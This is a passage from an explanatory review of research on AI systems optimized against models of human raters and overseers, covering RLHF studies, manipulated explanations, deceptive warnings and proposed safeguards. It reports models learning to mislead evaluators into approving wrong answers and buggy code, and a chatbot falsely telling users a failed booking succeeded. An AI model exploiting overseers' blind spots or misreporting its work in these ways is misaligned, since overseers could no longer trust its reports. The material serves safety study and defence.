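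Every search started from random numbers and did not use the AI system that made the recommendation, so the resulting explanation revealed nothing about how the system had reached its answer. The explanation was also only loosely tied to the recommendation, because the penalty for contradicting it is either 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. In practice, the hostile explanations matched the recommendations about as well as LIME's did, though less well than SHAP's.

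In the hostile version, the optimizer tried to make people treat two groups differently. In the income task, it steered them towards "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the other tasks, it steered them towards predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't, towards calling left-leaning texts biased, and towards calling texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people made each type of error about the two groups.

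In the helpful version, the target decision came from a statistical method that combines the recommendation with the judgement a person would make alone. This combination is often more accurate than either one by itself.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI system | Accuracy of the model of people | Hostile explanations | Helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | 74% | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate decisions |
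| Will this defendant reoffend? | 62% | 79% | Less fair (p < 0.05) | More accurate decisions |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 65% | Less fair (p < 0.01) | More accurate decisions |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 76% | Possibly less fair (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

The comparisons are with people who saw SHAP or LIME explanations, and between 46 and 92 people saw each kind of manipulated explanation. A p-value below 0.05 means chance alone would produce such a large difference less than one time in twenty. The hostile results are a little weaker than the table suggests, because Li and Yin measured fairness in two ways in every task, and no task showed a clear effect on both. The significant effects were on false positives in the income and reoffending tasks and on false negatives in the text-bias task.

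Random numbers shown as an explanation might also change people's decisions. A control group that saw unoptimized numbers would have ruled this out. The helpful version provides some evidence against it, because it used the same method and the same random starting points, and random numbers would be unlikely to make people more accurate than a genuine explanation does. In the toxicity task, people already scored above 80%, which left less room for improvement.

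In the text-bias task, the optimized explanations had a clear effect even though the model of people used to optimize them predicted only 65% of decisions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The data were also modest, with between 42 and 80 people per task. Li and Yin do not compare the size of the effects with what the model predicted, so we can't calculate how well the predicted effects transferred to real people.

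People also seem to have noticed little of the manipulation. They rated the explanations on six qualities, including usefulness, transparency and trust, and in most cases rated the manipulated ones about as highly as the standard ones. The clearest exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI system more with LIME's explanations than with the manipulated ones. The survey had no question about whether anything looked suspicious, so a few participants may have had doubts that the ratings didn't capture.

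Invented explanations led to better decisions than explanations calculated from the AI system itself. A developer who judged explanations by how well they helped people decide would therefore have preferred the invented ones, and overseers would have learned less about the system they were checking.

### Warnings computed for a perfectly rational opponent

Another way to steer a person's choice is to assume that they are perfectly rational and calculate what would influence them. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested this with a computer security game. A player tries to steal data from one of six computers, while two defenders each guard one computer. The player picks a computer and may then see a warning that somebody is monitoring it. Attacking an unguarded computer earns points, attacking a guarded one loses points, and withdrawing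 scores zero.

The warning always appears if the computer is guarded, but sometimes it is a bluff. If *m* is the probability that a defender is guarding the computer, the program bluffs on an unguarded computer with probability

(penalty × m / reward) / (1 − m)

One computer in the game had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and an *m* of 0.36, so the program bluffs with a probability of 0.36 / 0.64, or about 56%. The player sees a true warning 36% of the time and a false one 36% of the time. After a warning, an attack is equally likely to win or lose 5 points, so on average it is worth the same as withdrawing.

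The theory assumes that a rational player withdraws when the two options are equal. Warnings appeared on about two thirds of trials, so such a player would attack on only 33%. The 98 people who saw these warnings attacked on 79.4% of trials, compared with 98.4% for a group that saw no warnings. A rational player without warnings would always attack, so the share of the predicted effect that survived is

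(98.4 − 79.4) / (100 − 33) ≈ 0.28

The bluffs deterred some attacks, but the players' total scores were no lower than without warnings. Telling another group how often each warning was false made no significant difference, and that group attacked on 81.1% of trials.

Much of the prediction's error comes from a tie between attacking and withdrawing. The program bluffs as often as it can while a rational player would still withdraw after a warning, which makes the two choices exactly equal in value. A Boltzmann-rational player would then attack after half of the warnings, whatever the value of β. If the player nearly always attacked when there was no warning, they would attack on about 67% of trials overall. Measured against that prediction, 57% of the effect remained. Optimizing against a model with a sharp threshold tends to push the solution to the threshold, where a small error in the model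 can reverse the predicted choice.

Cranford and colleagues also built a model that bases each choice on past outcomes, giving more weight to recent and similar ones. It closely reproduced the players' average behaviour. The model also stores its own expectations, so high expectations fall slowly when it loses points. An earlier version without stored expectations attacked after only about half the warnings, while people attacked after nearly three quarters. The researchers revised the model to match people better, so its close fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been. They report that early attempts to design warnings around more realistic models of attackers brought only slight improvements.

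### Fitted and rational models compared

By these figures, the actual effect was 76% of the predicted effect with a network fitted to human choices and 28% with a perfectly rational model. This large gap comes from one experiment of each kind, and the experiments differed in more than the model. The people in the security game knew that the warnings could be false, while those choosing between squares did not know that anyone was trying to influence them. The fitted network had also learned from people playing the same game the researchers tested it in. A designer can apply a rational model to a new situation immediately because it requires no such data.

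*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model in the same game. Twenty-five teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that secretly planned when to lie, using a model of how much the team would trust it. Both models made the teams score worse, but a neural network fitted to people's behaviour did more harm than a simple cognitive model that counts the assistant's right and wrong answers. The cognitive model predicted how people would divide their trust less accurately than assuming they trust everybody equally. The two versions of the assistant also planned ahead by different amounts and optimised slightly different scores, so the choice of model may not explain all of the difference in harm.

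Fitted models can make errors when an adversary's search moves away from the data they were fitted to. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, with no more than ten internal units, to limit these errors. If a first attempt fails to produce the behaviour an experimenter wants, they suggest refitting the model to people's reactions and optimizing again. They expect that repeating this will often succeed, but they did not try it. An AI system that works with the same overseer every day would collect the data needed for refitting as it worked.

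## Language models trained against models of their raters

The network that helped steer people between two squares was tiny and covered one small game. Developers of language models fit far larger networks to people's judgements of text, then train the language models to write text that those networks score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the fitted network, a rater model for text, is called a reward model. A reward model has no prior, goal or plan that a developer could inspect, so it can be used to test whether the hazard depends on an explicit model of the overseer.

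### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score and predicts the choice with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options, here with β set to 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The Bradley–Terry rule is the only part of the reward model that a person can read, because whatever makes one answer score higher than another is spread over millions or billions of parameters.

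Developers can tune an image generator by passing gradients from the rater model into the picture, because colours can change by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate words, and there is nothing halfway between "certainly" and "perhaps". Ordinary RLHF therefore samples. The language model writes an answer, the reward model returns a score, and the training program applies

change in weights ∝ (score − expected score) × gradient of log P(answer)

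The gradient passes through the language model but not the reward model. Suppose a language model opens half its answers with "certainly" and half with "perhaps", and the reward model scores the confident ones 2 and the hesitant ones 1. The expected score is 1.5, which is subtracted from each answer's score before the update. Whichever word the language model samples, an update with a step size of 1 raises the log odds of "certainly" by 0.25, which increases its probability from 50% to 56%. The training program doesn't need to represent why the reward model favours confidence.

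### Wrong answers that people approved

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the results of such training on people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

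For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and a general one fitted to 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. They lacked the data to fit a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's rewards had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, slightly below the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63) and above the correlation between true correctness and people's judgements (0.49).

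| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs, two-test rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row, the false positive rate, covers only problems that the language model got wrong both before and after training.

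Carelessness does not explain the errors, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the column, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Its wrong programs often passed tests that the evaluators wrote themselves, which were not used in training. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

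In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the language models for true correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the other rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not cause the larger increases.

The evaluators approved more wrong outputs than before, even though they were paid to be right and could check. An artifact of the rater model would have raised predicted approval without changing the evaluators' own judgments. The search had therefore found blind spots in the evaluators, although it only sampled scores and nobody intended it to find them.

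### A reward model that never saw the story

However, the training had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that both reward models scored the arguments without access to the passage. The language model was given only the passage's opening, and by their estimate 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward it only for sounding right.

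Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward model, by supplying the passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They report that the original study's first author explained that judges in earlier work hadn't had the full passage either. They reply that those judges had other aids.

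Nobody repeated the human study, but the evaluators' mistakes were real, whatever caused the language model to write as it did. The experiment therefore still shows that optimizing against a rater model can exploit people's blind spots. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so to this extent, because a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones can reward correctness instead of persuasiveness. The programming result is less affected, although the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The flawed set-up also resembles some real oversight, since a manager who reads an agent's report without seeing the work is in much the same position as that reward model.

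### Simulated users who reward flattery

Companies can also train on the reactions of ordinary users, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), with language models playing the users. In each round, a chatbot held conversations, a simulated user rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

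The chatbot had started with safety training, but within a few rounds it was giving harmful answers that the simulated users liked. For example, when a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, which the user had no immediate way to check. In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

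These experiments tested a real chatbot on simulated users. They show that the chatbot could lose its safety training quickly and could learn to treat different kinds of user differently when this was rewarded. The ratings, the reactions to being misled and the 2% of users who were easy to exploit describe only the simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real users like this would be enough to cause the problem. They also point out that a language model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only errors that many raters share. A user reveals much more, so the model may also be able to exploit errors peculiar to that person.

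Some evidence does come from real people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and optimizing against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the earlier experiment, but they accept that optimizing for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in products.

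### A model of choices in general

Reward models predict little besides approval. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model meant to predict what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

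Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices of participants it had not trained on, compared with 57% for specialized cognitive models and 56% for the original Llama. These figures are converted from a logarithmic scale. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story, where magic carpets replaced spaceships.

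Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and so models behaviour but not cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable and reports that the behaviour Centaur generates is often hard to distinguish from people's.

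For an optimizer, whether Centaur's predictions hold on inputs unlike its training data matters more than whether it is a theory of cognition. Liu and Ding (2025) tested such inputs in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J, but it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialized models did. Its predictions were less accurate than with the proper instructions, so the instructions still had some effect. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies partly on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

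A text whose meaning has changed may therefore keep its score, much as metamers did with vision networks.

### Real customers and simulated ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers bringing the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same AI agent. Their index averages six scores covering conversational behaviour, the agent's success rate and customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

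The simulators were easier to please than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators, which volunteered more information and complained less. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale. A language model trained against such ratings would receive approval that real customers would not give, which is a model artifact.

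More capable language models weren't reliably better simulators, and four models built to imitate people did worse than most general ones. Telling one simulator how real users behave lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6, because some of its habits became more like people's while others became less like them. The human customers were playing a role, so the comparison may not capture how people act when their own money is at stake.

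*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for coding and writing too. Its 24 simulators failed to reproduce some user behaviors and produced others that real users don't show. GPT-4o-mini, which simulated some of the users in Williams and colleagues' study, scored 72.1 on Zhou and colleagues' index, so Williams and colleagues' results are a poor guide to how many real users would reward a misleading answer.

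### Overseers who change

Two papers from August 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted as models have improved. *AI Finds A Way* argues that language models trained on internet-scale data still exploit badly specified rewards, and that their wider abilities can make this worse. It collects 26 cases chosen for being surprising, so it can't show how common such behaviour is.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which long use of automated systems weakened people's vigilance and skill. A tired overseer approves quickly, and if developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will favour outputs that are easy to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues have evidence for parts of this loop but have not observed all of it. If they are right, H, the person's actual response, changes during training. A reward model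 fitted to alert raters would go out of date, and refitting it to tired ones would make it reproduce their new blind spots.

### Explicit and learned models compared

An explicit model is easier to inspect, as the vision model's expectation of daylight showed. The additions that turned Llama into Centaur are only 0.15% of Llama's size, but they still contain about 100 million numbers, and researchers find Centaur's errors mainly by trying inputs. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes how researchers also worked backwards from Centaur, revising a readable model of one task until it predicted nearly as well. But readability offers limited protection. Any developer could understand the two-test rule, and training against it still led people to approve more wrong programs.

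The two kinds of model also tend to err differently. An explicit model errs where its designer left something out, as when the kitchen observer had no explanation for random moves. A learned model picks up superficial cues and fails where it lacks data, in ways that are harder to foresee. It also learns the flaws in its data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful. A reward model fitted to all of the ratings would learn some verdicts that reflect how researchers asked the question more than what people value.

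Which kind of model is easier to exploit depends on what counts as success. A small differentiable model is quicker to search, but a learned model covers open-ended text, for which nobody has written an adequate explicit model, and it can contain human weaknesses that its developers never noticed. Judging by the few experiments on steering choices, the effects of exploiting a learned model also seem to carry over better to people. The learned model is therefore the more serious concern when the overseer reads reports and code, even though ordinary training can't differentiate through it to the text.

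## Ways to reduce the hazard

It matters which kind of error a remedy treats, because removing artifacts from the cognitive model can leave the overseer's own blind spots untouched, or even make them easier for the AI system to find.

### Using the model only to decode

An assistant's search for persuasive outputs runs through its predictions of how a person will respond, not through its decoding of what they want. A designer can block the search by fixing the predicted response at whatever the person would do after a default action a₀, such as the assistant doing nothing:

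value(a) = sum over θ and h of b(θ) × P(h | a₀, θ) × R(a, h; θ)

In the ordinary formula, the response h depends on the action a being considered. Here h does not depend on a, so the assistant gains nothing by changing what the person believes or chooses. This addresses both artifacts and blind spots because the planner no longer searches for a response.

The drawback is that much ordinary help works by changing what people do. In the software installation example, recording the result was worth 0.5 points because it changed what the person did next. If the assistant assumes that the person will do nothing, as they would without a record, recording is worth 0. Questions, warnings and explanations lose their value in the same way. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) describes WatChat, an assistant that infers the mistaken idea behind a programmer's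 surprise and composes an explanation to correct it. With the block in place, WatChat would have no reason to prefer that explanation to any other. A designer could restore some of this help by letting an assistant ask questions from a fixed list, with wording that nobody has optimized.

The block covers only the assistant's own planning. If developers train the assistant on people's approval, the training reintroduces the search. Decoding also has a loophole, because an assistant that acts while it is still learning can influence the behaviour it will later decode.

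### Learning that the assistant cannot steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this loophole with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking brings rewards more easily than medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

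Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. The process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. If μ stands for a possible world and the history is everything the learner has done and seen, an uninfluenceable process has the form

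P(goal | history) = sum over μ of P(goal | μ) × P(μ | history)

The learner's actions affect only the last factor, its evidence about which world it is in.

Preventing rigging isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being rewarded, so the process is not riggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

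One proposed solution is to base the goal on what would have happened without the assistant's influence. For example, an assistant that must maximize the reward someone writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if it instead had to maximize the reward that someone would have written had the assistant never been turned on.

The researchers tested this in a small grid, where money to the north is worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father stands closer than the mother. The ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and gives the two goals equal probability if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner's goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, which the researchers treated as the correct goal.

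| What the parents would say | Reward the ordinary learner expects | Its real reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because its goal changes only when it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since asking would commit it to a less rewarding goal. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

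The method removes the incentive to gain approval by exploiting an artifact or a blind spot. However, the assistant still needs a model of the person to estimate what they would have said. The method doesn't correct errors in that estimate or mistakes the person would have made without the assistant, although the assistant no longer gains by making them worse. The assistant may also still mislead people to achieve its goal, for example to get their permission.

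The method also makes the assistant harder to correct. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent".

### A predictor with no stake in its effects

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation LawZero and its collaborators, applies a similar principle to training. It proposes a system that answers questions with probabilities learned from a fixed collection of statements. The collection distinguishes "a source claimed X" from "X is true", so the system learns to estimate what is true as well as what people say.

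The predictor's training may not depend on what happens after somebody reads a prediction, and developers may not use such results to choose between saved versions of the system. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, rewards an answer for its effect on an evaluator. The predictor can still forecast how people will react to its answers, but its training never favours one reaction over another. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

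The main theorem limits the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized predictors by their scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. They support both claims with arguments rather than measurements, and the paper gives only requirements for the step that separates claims from facts.

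A network might still develop hidden goals and give plausible explanations while steering its readers. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a network would either reveal its planning in explanations that people can audit or have to sustain the coordinated errors that the theorem makes unlikely. They concede that they have not fully solved how to get a network to reveal everything it knows.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or agents built around the predictor. The agents matter most here because a predictor that honestly forecasts what a reader will believe is also an accurate model of the overseer. A separate program could query the predictor about thousands of draft reports and select the most persuasive one. The proposal puts any such planning in explicit code that people can audit and that the guardrail checks. The proposal addresses both artifacts and blind spots as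 long as nobody adds a search for outputs the overseer will approve.

### Several models instead of one

If different overseer models have different artifacts, developers can reduce the damage by combining the models' scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models for text. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but gave different scores to text optimized against one of them.

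Groups of five models were harder to exploit than single ones, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but the optimizer could still exploit errors that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimized them for factual accuracy and too wordy when they optimized them for quality.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula behind this limit. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

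variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging 100 models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 1% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine models reduces the variance to 56%, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 50.5%.

Language models tend to share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluators scored a language model's solutions to mathematics problems during training. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the combined score kept rising.

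Disagreement between models can serve as a warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an output is good. If every model scores an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot distinguish such cases, so developers need an outside check, such as running the program that the models are judging. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly gets around this limit by using contradictions that the models share to estimate a minimum amount of shared error. This method misses shared errors that are internally consistent, because they produce no contradictions.

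Combining overseer models has a more basic limit, because they are meant to predict what a person will think rather than what is true. If a report would fool the overseer, every accurate overseer model will predict approval. Combining the models therefore corrects for their artifacts but not for the overseer's blind spots, and it may direct more of the search towards those blind spots by making artifacts less rewarding.

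An assistant can also keep several models of a person and give each a probability. In Carey and Everitt's example, an assistant that was unsure how manipulation would affect a person's answer had reason to ask honestly instead. This protects people only when the models predict different effects for an action. If they all correctly predict that a misleading message will work, uncertainty gives the assistant no reason not to send it.

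### Limits on the search

Developers can also restrict how hard the system optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method by Jessica Taylor called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of outputs, such as a careful human writer, ranks the possible outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before:

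P(output from the quantilizer) ≤ P(output from the trusted source) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm each output does, which is never below zero, and adding up over all outputs gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted source / q

If one in 10,000 of the trusted writer's reports would mislead the overseer, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 will mislead them at most once in 100 reports. It reaches that rate only if every misleading report ranks in the top 1%. The bound applies to both artifacts and blind spots, and it holds even for heavy-tailed errors because it doesn't depend on how wrong the scores are. Picking the best of n samples from the trusted source has the same bound, with n in place of 1/q.

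The bound is useful only if harm is rare to begin with. If 5% of the trusted reports were misleading, every report selected with a q of 0.01 could be misleading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs a case where even a restricted search exploits an error that is common in the starting distribution. The true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04 while the score reaches 0.87. An unjustifiably confident tone could be such an error, since it is common in human writing.

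Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If an assistant picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted source.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. One score, for example, rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. Programs that maximized the score did badly at the real task in all three games, and quantilizers based on human demonstrations did better. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

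One of those two was pinball, the only game that met the condition for Carey's performance guarantee. The condition allows the score to overstate real performance but limits how far it can understate it. The pinball data had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when developers strengthen a search in some common ways, real reward changes direction at most once. Those cases therefore have a well-defined best stopping point, but developers can find it only by measuring real quality.

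### Testing the overseer first

Trials on new people expose artifacts but may miss blind spots, since new people may approve a bad output for the same reason the first group did. To find blind spots, testers need outputs whose quality they can establish independently, such as computer-generated scenes with known colours or programs with a thorough set of tests.

Developers can use such outputs to search for illusions. They can optimize wrong answers against an overseer model, show the highest-scoring ones to people, and keep the ones that fool people. The results indicate where overseers need more time, a measuring tool, or an automatic check. Collins and colleagues suggest using WatChat's method to design questions that reveal a learner's misconceptions. The same approach could test overseers before they start work.

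An audit like this helps developers correct overseers' blind spots, but it finds only those that the cognitive model reproduces. Developers who fix only these leave overseers vulnerable to deceptions that exploit the rest. The collected illusions are also dangerous, because anyone who obtains them can use them on the same overseers, and an AI system trained on them may learn which ones work.

It is less clear whether overseers can learn to resist being misled. People learned to distrust a robot's exaggerated paths, but not a mixture of honest and misleading ones. Telling players of the computer security game how often warnings were false made no significant difference. The training in *L-WISE* worked, but it taught people to recognize ordinary categories, not to resist illusions.

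To test directly whether training helps overseers, researchers could train them on one set of generated illusions, then test them on new ones mixed with honest outputs. Without the honest outputs, an overseer who had learned to reject everything would appear to have succeeded. Until such tests show a benefit, giving overseers better tools seems safer than relying on their training.

### Whether to model people at all

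In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer some AI systems to have no model of people. They argue that such models make audits less independent and programming mistakes more dangerous. If a mistake reverses a system's goal, the result is probably worse when the goal describes what people value than when it is about solving puzzles. They also think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. And if a system cares about people's values, others can gain influence over it by threatening those values.

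They call for more engineering work on systems without human models, for tasks such as proving theorems, and suggest that training in computer-generated worlds is less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. Avoiding human models would remove the cause of both kinds of error, since an optimizer can't search a model that doesn't exist. Overseers could still approve bad outputs, but mostly by chance or because developers had unintentionally selected for outputs that fool overseers.

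Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their arguments are decisive. A transit system is for people, so even describing the task of designing one reveals something about them, and puzzles contain traces of their designers. It is also unclear how a system that only proves theorems would lead to a future that people want.

A common objection to avoiding human models is that developers will build them anyway, because collecting feedback is much easier than fully describing a goal, and language models learn to predict people from text that people wrote. Avoiding human models would also mean giving up some oversight, since a system learns a lot about people when they judge its reasoning as well as its results. However, it may be easier to check that a system isn't modeling people at all than that it is modeling them for the right reasons. This argument is strongest for narrow scientific work and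 is of little use for an assistant that has to understand its user's requests.

Collins and colleagues accept that assistants need models of people and argue that designers should build these models explicitly. Chandra and Zhi-Xuan are co-authors, and the case studies include their inverse inverse planning and CLIPS. When a model is written as a probabilistic program, people can inspect and edit each assumption separately. Collins and colleagues argue that in systems trained for other purposes, any understanding of the user may be a brittle by-product. They also warn that models of people can be used to mislead, surveil or manipulate them.

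Inspection helps mainly with artifacts and doesn't remove blind spots. A stronger argument for explicit models, in the small worlds they cover so far, is that they make other remedies possible. A designer can fix the predicted response only if they know which part of the system calculates it. A language model may use the same weights to predict a reader's reaction and to choose its words, which leaves no obvious place to separate the two.
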